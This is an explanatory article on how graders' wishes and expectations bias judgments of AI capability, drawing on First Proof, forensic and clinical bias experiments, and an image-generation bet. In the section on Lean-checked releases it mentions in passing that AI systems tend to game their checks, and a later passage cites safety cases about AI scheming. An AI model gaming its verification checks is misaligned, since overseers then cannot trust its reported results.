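# Motivated grading in demonstrations of AI capability and incapability

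## Graders, demonstrations and the two directions of bias

Motivated grading occurs when the score a grader gives a piece of work depends on what the grader wants to be true. It has become a practical problem in the study of artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems now produce proofs, essays, pictures and research plans. No answer key covers every form that good work can take, so someone has to judge whether the work succeeded. Companies, critics and governments then treat that judgment as evidence of what AI can do, and many of them hope for a particular answer. That hope can bias the grading towards hailing weak work as a breakthrough or dismissing good work as a trick.

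An open-ended output is an answer with no single correct form, so scoring it requires judgment. The grader is the person, panel or program that decides whether the output succeeded or how good it is. Graders often work from a rubric, which is the written scoring criteria, including any reference answer. One rubric format in *QED-Nano* (2026), a paper on training a small model to write proofs, runs from 0 to 7 points and lists checkpoints that earn credit, items that earn none, and deductions. A capability demonstration is a published test or example offered as evidence that an AI system can do something, and an incapability demonstration is one offered as evidence that it cannot.

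### A correct proof with a missing citation

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published. In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems on ten problems and recruited 30 experts to referee the results. Each solution's final rating was essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject, and the top two ratings counted as a pass.

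The geometer Richard Schwartz, who contributed Problem 2, had recently proved that a paper Möbius band (a strip with a half-twist, joined at the ends) must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he recast the question for surfaces assembled from triangles whose edges change length, so that nobody could just quote the published theorem. A system from the University of California, Los Angeles, submitted a correct proof. Half of the proof closely followed Schwartz's published argument, down to the labels T, B, D and H. The bibliography listed two much older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's.

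An enthusiast would pass this proof and could easily defend the grade, because the task was to prove a statement and the system proved it. Schwartz had written beforehand that an AI might succeed by recognising the earlier paper, understanding its proofs and translating them into the new setting, which is roughly what happened. A sceptic would fail the proof and could defend that grade equally well, because the project set out to measure research ability, and research includes crediting the ideas one uses. Another submission to the same problem had the same fault, and the editors wrote that a journal would probably have rejected it at once if a human had sent it in.

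The editors graded the proof "minor revisions", which counted as a pass. They had told referees to give any comprehensible and correct solution at least that grade, however bad its citations. If they had instead told referees to fail solutions with bad citations, the same proof would have failed.

### Where judgment enters

A grader, or whoever organises the grading, makes five decisions before a result is published: what counts as success, which attempts count, how to interpret ambiguous results, how to give partial credit, and how to summarise the results.

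The first of these applies even in mathematics, where computers can now check proofs. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that smooth fluid motion can break down when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for a problem about such breakdowns. According to Scientific American, the result solves the prize problem as written, but the problem many experts have in mind involves no external force. Two people can therefore agree on every line of the proof and still disagree about whether OpenAI solved "the" problem. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, makes the general point that once someone has fixed a formal statement, software such as the proof checker Lean can settle whether a proof establishes it, but people still have to choose the statement beforehand and understand the proof afterwards.

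The choice of which statement to formalize causes problems. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the code for around 38 of those 290 does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The post also describes two reactions to such releases. Some people take the presence of Lean code as proof that a paper is correct. Others think the code means little, because Lean has had a bug in the past and AI systems tend to game their checks. Both groups could instead read the formal statement and compile the code.

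A panel of physicists did that kind of work on another OpenAI result, a construction of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was the right one. A grader who wanted the submission to fail could have stopped there, but the panel wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

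The choice of which attempts to count can change a score even when every grade stays the same. One First Proof entrant, ProofCouncil, produced nothing on Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept timing out. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports six passes out of ten, then drops Problem 6 from the rest of its analysis as uninformative. In the third round, in October 2026, another system, Siege, declined to submit five of its ten answers, and the organisers scored each of the five as zero, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Siege solved three problems, which is 30 per cent of the set and 60 per cent of what it submitted. Treating an outage differently from a refusal is defensible, but a motivated grader can choose whichever denominator gives the result they want. Some attempts never reach a grader. When OpenAI announced that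 an unreleased model had solved ten major open problems, its researcher Noam Brown added that "we did try other major problems without success", as thezvi records in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

Ambiguity usually comes from a step in the output that has no supporting argument. A referee of the Möbius proof found one unclear step, which turned out to follow immediately from a formula in linear algebra textbooks. Another system's answer to Problem 3, in probability, relied on two lemmas that it attributed to the literature. The referees could not find them there, and a slightly weaker form of one would settle a conjecture that is still open. The two gaps look much alike on the page, so a grader who does not check them has to guess, and a preference can influence that guess.

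In the second round of First Proof, the editors accepted one incomplete answer from ProofCouncil and rejected another because the questions differed. The rejected answer, to Problem 4, made progress beyond the existing literature and was open about not proving the theorem, but the task was to prove one proposition. The accepted answer was to Problem 3, where the task was to find the probabilities for which an inequality holds, and the problem's contributors did not have a full answer either. Under a rubric with checkpoints, the rejected attempt might well have earned several points. The third round scored submissions from −1 to 1 but counted 0.5 or better as correct, so each submission was still judged either correct or not.

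The last step, summarizing the results, can mislead in either direction. Abouzaid and colleagues report that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this figure pools four systems, so it is not any single system's score. ProofCouncil passed six by its developers' count. In the other direction, the First Proof introduction calls Problem 4 the clearest case of "complete failure", with no substantial progress by any system, while the detailed results describe ProofCouncil's attempt as making "non-trivial progress". The two descriptions are compatible, but a reader who sees only the first will think less of the system than one who sees only the second.

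### What makes a grade motivated

Somebody has to make these decisions, so none of them is suspect in itself. Researchers can test for motivated grading by giving the same outputs to graders who favour a claim and graders who oppose it, then subtracting the opponents' average score from the supporters'. If supporters average 5.5 out of 7 and opponents 3.5 on the same proofs, the difference is 2 points.

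Unlike bias, random error tends to cancel out when there are enough graders on each side. Two referees of another First Proof solution agreed that its mathematics was right, but one called it essentially flawless and the other asked for minor revisions. Disagreements like this can be explained without a motive.

A strict grader may fail most submissions without being biased, as long as they hold welcome and unwelcome results to the same standard. *QED-Nano*, for example, compares five sets of grading instructions with different philosophies, one of them labelled "strict". Strictness introduces bias when someone chooses the strict standard because of whom it will fail, or applies it to only one party. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes comparisons in which the human participants received instructions and practice trials and the models received neither.

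A motivated grader usually believes the score, unlike a fraudulent grader, who knows it is false. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Kunda (1990) defined motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome" of a reasoning task. Kunda proposed that people who want a conclusion search their memory for beliefs and rules that would support it, and accept it only if they can assemble a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They do not notice that the search was one-sided, or that a different wish might have led them to an equally good case for the opposite view. Kunda called this the "illusion of objectivity", a term borrowed from earlier researchers.

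Experts are susceptible to motivated reasoning too. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan cites research in which expert scientists favoured the results they hoped for even when they evaluated evidence carefully and deliberately. He adds that people who see motivated reasoning only in their opponents may be engaging in it themselves.

Kunda's account also implies a limit on bias, since people can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. One First Proof submission opened with two inequalities that a short scaling argument shows to be false, and even a grader who strongly favoured the AI would be very unlikely to pass it. The Möbius proof left far more room for judgment, so graders on opposing sides should differ most on work of that kind.

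Critics of early research on motivated reasoning argued that people might reach self-serving conclusions simply because those conclusions seemed more plausible given what they already believed. This objection applies with some force to grading. A mathematician who has read fifty bad machine proofs may distrust the fifty-first without wanting it to fail. Enthusiasts and sceptics differ in what they expect as well as what they want, so a gap between their scores does not by itself show whether expectations or wishes caused it. The gap also does not show which camp's scores are right. Measuring the effect of wishes requires an experiment that changes what graders want without changing what they expect.

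### Who has a stake

Developers have the most obvious interest in the grading. Sam Altman of OpenAI announced in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and every research result that graders pass makes those targets look more credible. Some developers are academics. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey that covers First Proof, discloses that nine of its authors developed or led one of the competing systems. First Proof itself accepted unrestricted donations from two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The donations help pay for creating problems and refereeing, but not for its editors or directors.

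A rival developer would like the same result to look smaller. When OpenAI claimed six out of ten on the first First Proof round, Anthropic (2026) praised the test but cautioned that the details of how the problems were solved "matter a lot". The caution served Anthropic's interest, but it was also right, because the organisers of that round neither graded the answers nor checked how much humans had helped. By September, a dispute over credit for the fluid result had made the rivalry so bitter that 25 Fields Medal winners signed a warning that competition among AI companies could damage mathematics, as The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reported.

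Sceptics who have taken public positions have reputations to protect. An essay in the magazine Asterisk discusses a New York Times article in which the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that ChatGPT could not explain the rules of syntax. He suggested that such programs might well misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to". Readers tried it, and ChatGPT interpreted the sentence correctly. The essay compares this with the history of animal psychology, in which people have erred in both directions. A horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's face, and its owner sincerely believed in its talent. Partly in reaction to such credulity, a later generation of researchers refused to credit animals with minds at all, and missed a great deal.

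Professionals whose own work is at issue have both the knowledge to judge a result and a personal stake in the judgment. One referee of the Möbius proof complained that "mine" was the paper missing from its bibliography. Few people were better qualified to check the proof or had more reason to resent it. Resentment is not inevitable, though. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the theorist Yuen describes leaving a problem open in 2016 and always meaning to return to it. After OpenAI's model solved it, Yuen wrote of presuming that the proof was correct.

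Safety researchers can share developers' incentive to grade AI results favourably. An organisation that warns of dangerous AI has reason to want impressive results taken seriously. One such organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes Altman's targets in the notes to *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026). Journalists need a story, and a surprising success makes a better one than a dull explanation. Asterisk observes of animal research that hardly anyone shares a video of a salmon failing to recognise itself in a mirror. Journalists also have reason to report the downfall of a famous claim, since that makes a good story too.

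Developers want their models to succeed at tasks like proving theorems but fail at dangerous ones like planning a cyberattack. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) found that developers relied mainly on "inability arguments", which hold that a system is safe because it lacks the skill to cause catastrophe. A low score supports such an argument and can decide whether the company may release the model.

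### Showing presence and showing absence

Demonstrations of capability and incapability also require different evidence. A system can do something if it succeeds under at least one fair set of conditions, and cannot if it fails under all of them. One sound success therefore proves capability, while any number of failures shows only that those attempts failed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the strong claim that completing a task "conclusively establishes the presence" of a capability, so tests set a lower bound on what a system can do.

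*Agentic Large Language Models* disagrees, holding that a single passed test does not establish a capacity. Much of the dispute is about what "capability" means. *Just aware enough* (2026) adopts Harding and Sharadin's definition, by which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed, under suitable conditions, when it "tries". One correct proof shows that a system can produce such a proof at least once, but not that it would do so reliably. The success also has to come from the system's own work rather than from luck, memorised answers or human help, such as the unintended cues that let the horse Clever Hans give correct answers for years.

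Failures can also mislead, because a subject can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Gibbons ignored tools that experimenters laid on the ground but readily used the same tools when they hung from a branch, because a gibbon's hands are poorly suited to picking things up off the ground. Similarly, GPT-3, an early language model, often got word problems wrong until users added the phrase "Let's think step by step". Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, its expression on a given occasion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) applies this distinction to AI, where a failed performance does not necessarily mean that the competence is missing.

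If capable people try hard, in varied ways, to get a system to do something and it never succeeds, each failure makes it less likely that the system has the capability. But the conclusion should not go beyond what was tested. A month before hearing of OpenAI's proof, Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem, and it made little progress. That was fair evidence about GPT-5.5 under one person's prompting, but it would have been a poor basis for saying that AI could not solve the problem.

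*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream AI research shows what a system can do, while alignment research must show what nobody can make it do. The second is harder to show, but either claim may depend on a single grade. Suppose a system fails 99 times and on the hundredth attempt writes a correct proof in ugly notation. Passing the proof establishes that the system can do the task at least occasionally, whereas failing it makes the record a hundred straight failures, and the demonstration of incapability looks thorough.

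## How far expectations and interests move a grade

The experiments that come closest to isolating a grader's bias give graders the same work but vary what they believe about it or which side they think they are working for. Most come from forensic psychology, medicine and the study of animal behaviour, and few concern AI. Scores usually move towards what the grader expects or the employer wants, but the size of the shift varies widely, and some experiments found none.

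### Experts hired by one side

Courts in the United States often ask psychologists and psychiatrists to judge how dangerous an offender is. These experts are supposed to be impartial, but the prosecution or the defence usually hires and pays them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 experts to score the same case files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

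Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes an elaborate deception in which researchers offered free training on two common risk-assessment tools to experts who would come back later and score case files for $100 each. Three weeks after the training, the experts met a lawyer who said that a large case was under way over whether to confine a group of sex offenders long-term. He told half of the experts that he represented the prosecution and the other half that he represented the defence. He spoke for 15 minutes, tailoring what he said to that side, and then left. Everyone then scored the same three offenders, and some scored a fourth. Only four of the 108 experts guessed that the job was fake.

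One of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, requires the expert to judge an offender's personality. A score of 30 or more is usually considered dangerous. The prosecution's experts scored each of the three offenders about three points higher, on average, than the defence's experts did. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29 per cent of these pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Boccaccini said that ordinary variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent of pairs.

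The largest effect in the experiment was a Cohen's d of 0.85, which means that the two groups' average scores differed by 0.85 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread within the groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average expert on one side gave a higher score than about 80 per cent of the experts on the other. The effect was smaller on the second tool, the Static-99, which is more standardised and leaves less to the expert's judgment.

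Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science that not every expert showed the bias. Experience, specialty and attitude towards sex offenders did not predict who would show it. The experts were also poor at spotting it. When the researchers sent them the results and asked who was most vulnerable, public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced experts. This is what we would expect from Kunda's "illusion of objectivity".

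Earlier evidence on hired experts came mostly from real court cases. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that such field studies can show partiality but cannot explain it, because they are not true experiments. A lawyer might choose an expert who already favors the lawyer's side, in which case the two sides' experts would disagree even if being hired had no effect on them. Murrie and Boccaccini ruled this out by choosing which side each expert worked for. The same ambiguity arises when an AI company quotes a mathematician who admires its proof. The company may have influenced the mathematician, or it may have asked several and quoted the one who was impressed.

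### Loyalty, money and one-sided information

*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes three ways in which being hired by one side could bias an expert. Experts may come to feel that they belong to a team. They may develop tunnel vision, so that they notice evidence for their side and pay less attention to contrary evidence. Or they may depend on the client for money and hesitate to disappoint them.

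The American experiment combined all of these. Both groups earned the same fee, so the amount cannot explain the gap, but the hope of more work from the same client might. The lawyer's talk could also have changed both what the experts expected to find in the files and which side they wanted to help. The experiment is therefore good evidence that working for a side can change an expert's score, but much weaker evidence about why.

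Otzipka and Volbert ran an experiment in Germany, with less clear results. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a deliberately ambiguous case of suspected child sexual abuse. Each participant first read a letter and a summary of a phone call from a supposed client, either the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the allegations were to be credible. The average rating was about 20 among those working for the defence, 27 for the alleged victim's lawyer and 28 for the court. These differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060).

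The participants also listed the facts they found most compelling. Two coders marked each fact as favouring the defence (−1), favouring the alleged victim (+1) or neutral (0), and averaged the marks for each participant. Participants working for the defence scored 0.19 lower than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer, a barely significant difference (p = 0.047). Otzipka and Volbert treat the choice of facts as evidence of allegiance and the credibility ratings as a null result. The two p-values are very close, so I would not read much into the contrast between the two results.

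The effect may have been weaker because participants earned a voucher worth €5 or €7, had no prospect of further work and never met a lawyer. German rules may also have contributed, since they require experts to rule out other explanations before accepting an allegation, and participants in every group gave low ratings. The researchers planned for at least 206 participants but could not find enough people with the right training, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

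Other attempts have also had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert describe two earlier studies that used the same letters from opposing parties. The letters biased participants in Sauerland and colleagues' study but not in Arbiyah and colleagues'. As Kunda's account would predict, McAuliff and Arter found allegiance mainly in ambiguous cases, where no strong evidence pointed to one conclusion.

### Knowing who received the treatment

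In some clinical trials, two sets of assessors judge the same outcome, and only one set knows which patients received the new treatment. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues analysed 21 such trials with 4,391 patients in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012). Most of the outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed.

They compared the blinded and unblinded assessors using odds ratios. Suppose 100 patients receive a new treatment and 100 receive the old one. A blinded assessor, who does not know which treatment each patient received, counts 40 unhealed wounds in the new-treatment group and 50 in the other. The odds of failure are 40 to 60 and 50 to 50, so the odds ratio is 0.67. An assessor who knows the treatments counts ten borderline wounds in the new-treatment group as healed, leaving only 30 failures. The odds ratio falls to 0.43,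 which makes the new treatment look better. Dividing 0.43 by 0.67 gives 0.64.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues found the same average across the real trials, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. They describe it as a 36 per cent exaggeration of the odds ratio. In the median trial, reclassifying only about 3 per cent of patients would have removed the difference between blinded and unblinded results. Where the data allowed a comparison, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78 per cent of patients. Their disagreements exaggerated the treatment's effect because unblinded assessors recorded 35 per cent fewer failures than blinded ones among patients on the new treatment, but only 18 per cent fewer among the others.

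A test of AI may contain far fewer items than a clinical trial. A round of First Proof has ten problems, so if two panels disagree on whether one proof passes, their pass rates differ by ten percentage points.

Later evidence suggests a smaller average bias. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled three studies, covering 83 trials, that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials. The ratio was 0.86 (confidence interval 0.81 to 0.92), a 14 per cent exaggeration. For outcomes measured on a scale, the only such study found that unblinded assessors overstated the benefit by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

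Comparisons between separate blinded and unblinded trials are less consistent. Pitre and colleagues obtained a ratio of 0.82 from twelve such studies, but the only one with an adjusted estimate found no clear effect (1.04, interval 0.88 to 1.22). Trials that blind their assessors may differ from other trials in many ways, including how carefully the researchers ran them. Comparisons within a trial avoid most of that problem, so 14 per cent is a better guide than 36 per cent to the typical bias. The bias also varies widely between trials. In six of the 21 trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues analysed, the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones.

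An assessor who knows the treatment may expect it to work, want it to work, or both. Hróbjartsson and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of wanting it to work by rating how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial, on the assumption that more involved assessors would care more about the result. They found no significant link between involvement and bias (p = 0.60), but with only 21 trials and an indirect measure, they could have missed a real link. The bias also looked larger for clearly subjective outcomes than for moderately subjective ones, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

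### Expecting a result

People with nothing to gain can still score what they expect to see. Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014) showed veterinary students the same animal recordings twice, slightly altering the second version so they would not recognise it. They received correct information about the animals on one viewing and false information on the other.

In three trials, false information changed how students scored animals. Students saw a higher ratio of friendly to hostile behaviour in pigs when they believed that breeders had selected the animals for sociability. They scored cattle as panting harder when they believed that the air was 5 °C warmer than it was. They also attributed more positive emotions to hens that supposedly came from an organic farm. The students had nothing to gain from a higher panting score, so the cattle result is a very clear example of the effect of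 expectation. The hen result is harder to classify because the size of the bias depended on the students' opinions of organic farming. A student who approves of organic farms may expect happier hens there and may also want to find them.

A more recent experiment shows how hard it can be to control what people expect. In *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias*, Keaney, Jones and Mulder (2024) had 81 students watch the same one-minute video of about 200 pigeons. Each student was first sent one of two texts at random, suggesting that the birds were either close to starvation or overfed. The text had no detectable effect on the students' estimates of the pecking rate, but 24 students reported the opposite expectation to the one their text implied. When students were grouped by reported expectation instead, those who expected hungry birds counted about 11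 pecks a minute and those who expected well-fed birds about 7.

This second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the students' reported expectations were not randomly assigned. The researchers appear to have asked for them when the students submitted their counts. A student who had just watched a pigeon peck rapidly might have concluded that it was hungry and reported that as their expectation.

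The students' choice of birds probably explains much of the error. Each student picked two pigeons to watch, and only 10 per cent of the chosen birds never fed, compared with 34 per cent of birds the researchers picked at random. Keaney and colleagues think expecting hunger made students more likely to choose a feeding bird, rather than more likely to miscount its pecks.

### What people believe about an AI

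In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested whether a description of an AI model changes how people rate it. They recruited 162 US workers online and gave each one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. A web page introduced the model with a name, a release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants saw an accurate page, another third saw one describing a better model than the one they were using, and the rest saw one describing a worse model. Everyone then used their assigned model to reproduce a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

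Before using the model, participants given the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and those given the unflattering one rated it at 4.79 (d = 0.66). After the three tasks, the first group had lowered its ratings and the second had raised them. A gap remained even though the first group was using weaker models on average.

The description had no significant effect on the quality of what people produced. GPT-5 graded the pictures, messages and acronyms, and its scores rose with the model's true capability. But at least on the acronyms, participants who thought they had a weak model sent it longer and more collaborative messages, while those who thought they had a strong one submitted acronyms closer to the model's own wording.

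Morabito and colleagues attribute the initial gap to the web page, but they describe participants answering the first questionnaire before seeing the page. If that order is correct, the page cannot have caused the gap, and some of the later narrowing could be chance differences evening out. If the description is wrong about the order, the result is a fairly large effect of expectation.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings, including the preference data behind public leaderboards, measure how well expectations were managed at least as much as they measure the model itself. Part of their evidence is that whether the model met a participant's expectations predicted how that person's opinion of it changed, while the quality of the participant's work did not. But the quality scores were noisy, which can hide a real relationship. GPT-5's grades correlated only weakly with those of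 human raters (about 0.30), who agreed no better with one another. Asking whether a model met expectations is also close to asking whether one's opinion of it went up. And each participant rated a single named model, whereas a leaderboard may ask people to compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that people's ratings of a model they have used can reflect what they heard about it beforehand.

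The participants were also rating a tool, each on the basis of a different conversation, so the experiment did not hold the output fixed. Studies of authorship labels come closer to grading. Morabito and colleagues cite *Human bias in the face of AI* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) as showing that people rate content lower when it is labelled as AI-generated, regardless of its quality. A flattering description of a model biases ratings the other way, towards hype. An announcement that a celebrated new model has written a proof gives the reader both cues, and it is hard to predict which would have the stronger effect.

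Readers may give text a lower score when it is labelled as AI-written for several reasons. They may expect machine prose to be bland and therefore notice the bland sentences. They may feel loyal to human writers or, if they write professionally, fear for their income. The label can also be a legitimate reason for a lower score if the rubric includes something that depends on authorship, as with a love letter, which most people value less if a chatbot wrote it. But a proof is correct or incorrect regardless of who wrote it, so a change in that verdict because of a label is a sign of bias.

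### Separating expectation from interest

The cause of a grader's bias matters because different causes call for different remedies. Hiding the source of a proof can stop a grader from marking it down because a machine wrote it. It does much less to correct the bias of a grader who works for the developer and knows that every proof came from the developer's system. Paying that grader a fixed fee would remove the reward for a particular verdict, but it would not change an honest belief that the system is good or a feeling of being part of the team.

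None of the experiments described here randomly assigned expert graders of AI output to a side. Such an experiment could borrow most of its design from Murrie and Boccaccini. Researchers would recruit mathematicians to score AI-written proofs of uncertain quality, telling half that they were consulting for the developer and half that they were consulting for one of its critics. Everyone would receive the same facts about the system and the same fee, so neither one-sided information nor unequal pay could explain a difference between the sides. A further group could receive a bonus tied to the verdict, which would show how much a financial stake adds to the effect of allegiance.

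Until someone runs such an experiment, estimates of how far allegiance moves grades of AI work must come from other fields. The d of 0.85 from forensic psychology is the largest effect in a single experiment, and the German results suggest the effect can be much smaller. But the American experts had spent only 15 minutes with their supposed client, while a company's founder or a prominent sceptic may have spent years publicly arguing for one side, and no experiment can randomly assign that kind of commitment.

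## Fixing the success criteria before seeing the outputs

Expectations and loyalties influence a grade most when the criteria are open to interpretation. Graders who choose the criteria after reading the work have the most freedom, because they can decide that whatever it did well is what matters. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment in which people compared a man and a woman for the job of police chief. They tended to treat street experience as essential when the man had it, and education as essential when he had that instead. People who committed to criteria in advance showed less bias.

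Preregistration is the same remedy applied to research. Whoever runs the test records the criteria and the planned analysis in a dated, public document before anyone sees the outputs.

### How to preregister a rubric

A full preregistration takes six steps:

1. State the claim, and say what result would count against it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to name the evidence that could have changed their conclusion.
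2. Define a pass and a fail, and attach borderline examples with a ruling on each. First Proof's instruction not to fail correct proofs for bad citations was a ruling of this kind.
3. Fix the reference answer, if the task has one, and list the alternative forms that graders should accept.
4. Name the judge and a substitute, and say how many graders must agree.
5. Date the document and publish it. If publication would let developers train a model on the questions, the organiser can lodge the rubric with a credible third party instead, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* also accepts.
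6. Log every later change, with its date, the reason for it and whether anyone had already seen the outputs.

The choice of tasks should also be fixed in advance, because someone who tries tasks on a model before choosing them can produce almost any score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, therefore asks whether developers published a timestamped plan before they finished building the test, and whether that plan stated the intended claims and the rules for including tasks.

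Changing a plan does no harm if readers can see when it changed. For *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) registered four criteria at 00:36 UTC on 1 October 2026, all of which the model had to meet to count as a success. At 15:31 the same day, Li filed an amendment that applied them to a different version of the model, the one intended for release. That version had not yet produced any test predictions, so its score could not have prompted the change.

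### A bet about five pictures

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw most of the things a user named, but it often combined them wrongly. If a user asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick tended to end up on the astronaut. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicted that slightly better models would solve most such problems within months. A commenter called Vitor replied that the task required "an actual internal world model", which systems like DALL-E lacked. They bet $100 on five scenes:

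- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting set in a factory, where a man is "looking at a cat wearing a top hat"
- a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball

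On 1 June 2025 they would give these prompts to the best image model then available and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if at least three of the five prompts produced an image with the scene "correct in every particular". The writer Gwern would judge if the two disagreed. These terms covered most of the six steps but included no borderline examples and did not list the particulars each image had to get right.

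Three months later, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced every person in the prompts with a robot. He judged that Imagen got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. The supposed farmer was a robot in "a little hat", which he accepted because the switch to robots had made the farmer harder to draw. In the same post, he refused to credit DALL-E 2 with a farmer who stood in front of a cathedral instead of inside it, and said he was being unkind. Each ruling is defensible, but together they made DALL-E 2 look worse and Imagen look better, which favored Alexander's side of the bet. He explained both rulings, so readers could object.

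A clear rule left much less to argue about. Another Google model, PARTI, drew two scenes correctly within ten images and a third on its eleventh attempt, so Alexander scored it two out of five.

Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI systems, then asked ten of its workers to grade the Imagen pictures. Nine passed the best cat picture. They split five to five on the best llama picture, because some thought the object on the llama's rump was a globe rather than a bell. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. The workers therefore passed one scene, or two if the tie counts as a pass, and Alexander needed three.

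Chen also showed workers the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody guessed that the bell was on the llama's tail, and nobody mentioned a farmer or a cathedral. This method stops graders from seeing something only because the prompt told them to look for it. It is also a harsh test, because people leave out details that are there. Nobody mentioned a factory in the cat scene either, though that was the one scene the graders clearly passed.

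Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until June 2025. The forecasting site Metaculus opened a question, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), which required a win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The community forecast stood at 90 per cent. In early 2024 Surge AI had five workers grade new pictures. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 passed two scenes, the cat and the farmer, and Midjourney passed none. DALL-E 3 came close on a third scene. In one picture the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut, and in another the astronaut held the fox but the lipstick looked more like a tongue or a cherry. The Metaculus question resolved to "No". The forecasters may have judged the progress of image models quite well but underestimated how strict the judge would be.

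By December 2024 people were no longer sure who the judge was. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, gave Google's newest model four out of five. It said the official judge appeared to be Chen, "a very strict grader", although the bet's terms had named Gwern. Alexander later gave what seem to be the same pictures three out of five, because he could see no lipstick on the fox. He had tried and failed to reach Chen for a ruling.

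The bet ended with pictures that OpenAI's GPT-4o generated on 1 June 2025. Alexander scored them five out of five in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten that July, and Gwern agreed that he had won. Alexander also conceded that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which he now thought had got some scenes right by coincidence.

### What better wording would have settled

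A few more words in June 2022 would have prevented some of these arguments. "Looking at a cat wearing a top hat" can mean that the man is wearing the hat, and several of Chen's graders noticed the ambiguity. "A cat that is wearing a top hat" would have removed it.

For three years, it was unclear whether the basketballs counted as red. Surge's graders found most of them more orange than red in both of their tests. Gwern accepted GPT-4o's ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, while an Astral Codex Ten commenter called it "obviously orange", the normal colour of a basketball. Attaching a colour sample to the terms or asking for a blue ball would have settled the question. By 2025 the colour no longer affected the bet, since GPT-4o had got four other scenes right and needed three.

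The terms could also have listed the "particulars". The llama prompt contains about seven: a child, a llama, the child riding the llama, a bell, the bell being on the tail, a desert and the style. Graders would then have known whether style counted. One of Chen's workers failed the cat picture partly because it did not look like an oil painting, and Alexander marked down the raven picture of December 2024 because it was not stained glass.

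The bet's terms also needed a rule for models that refuse to draw people. Alexander's 2022 post describes the robots used instead as "not-in-the-original-bet", while his 2025 post says that he and Vitor had agreed to them. Both can be true if they agreed after making the original bet, and a dated note would have shown when.

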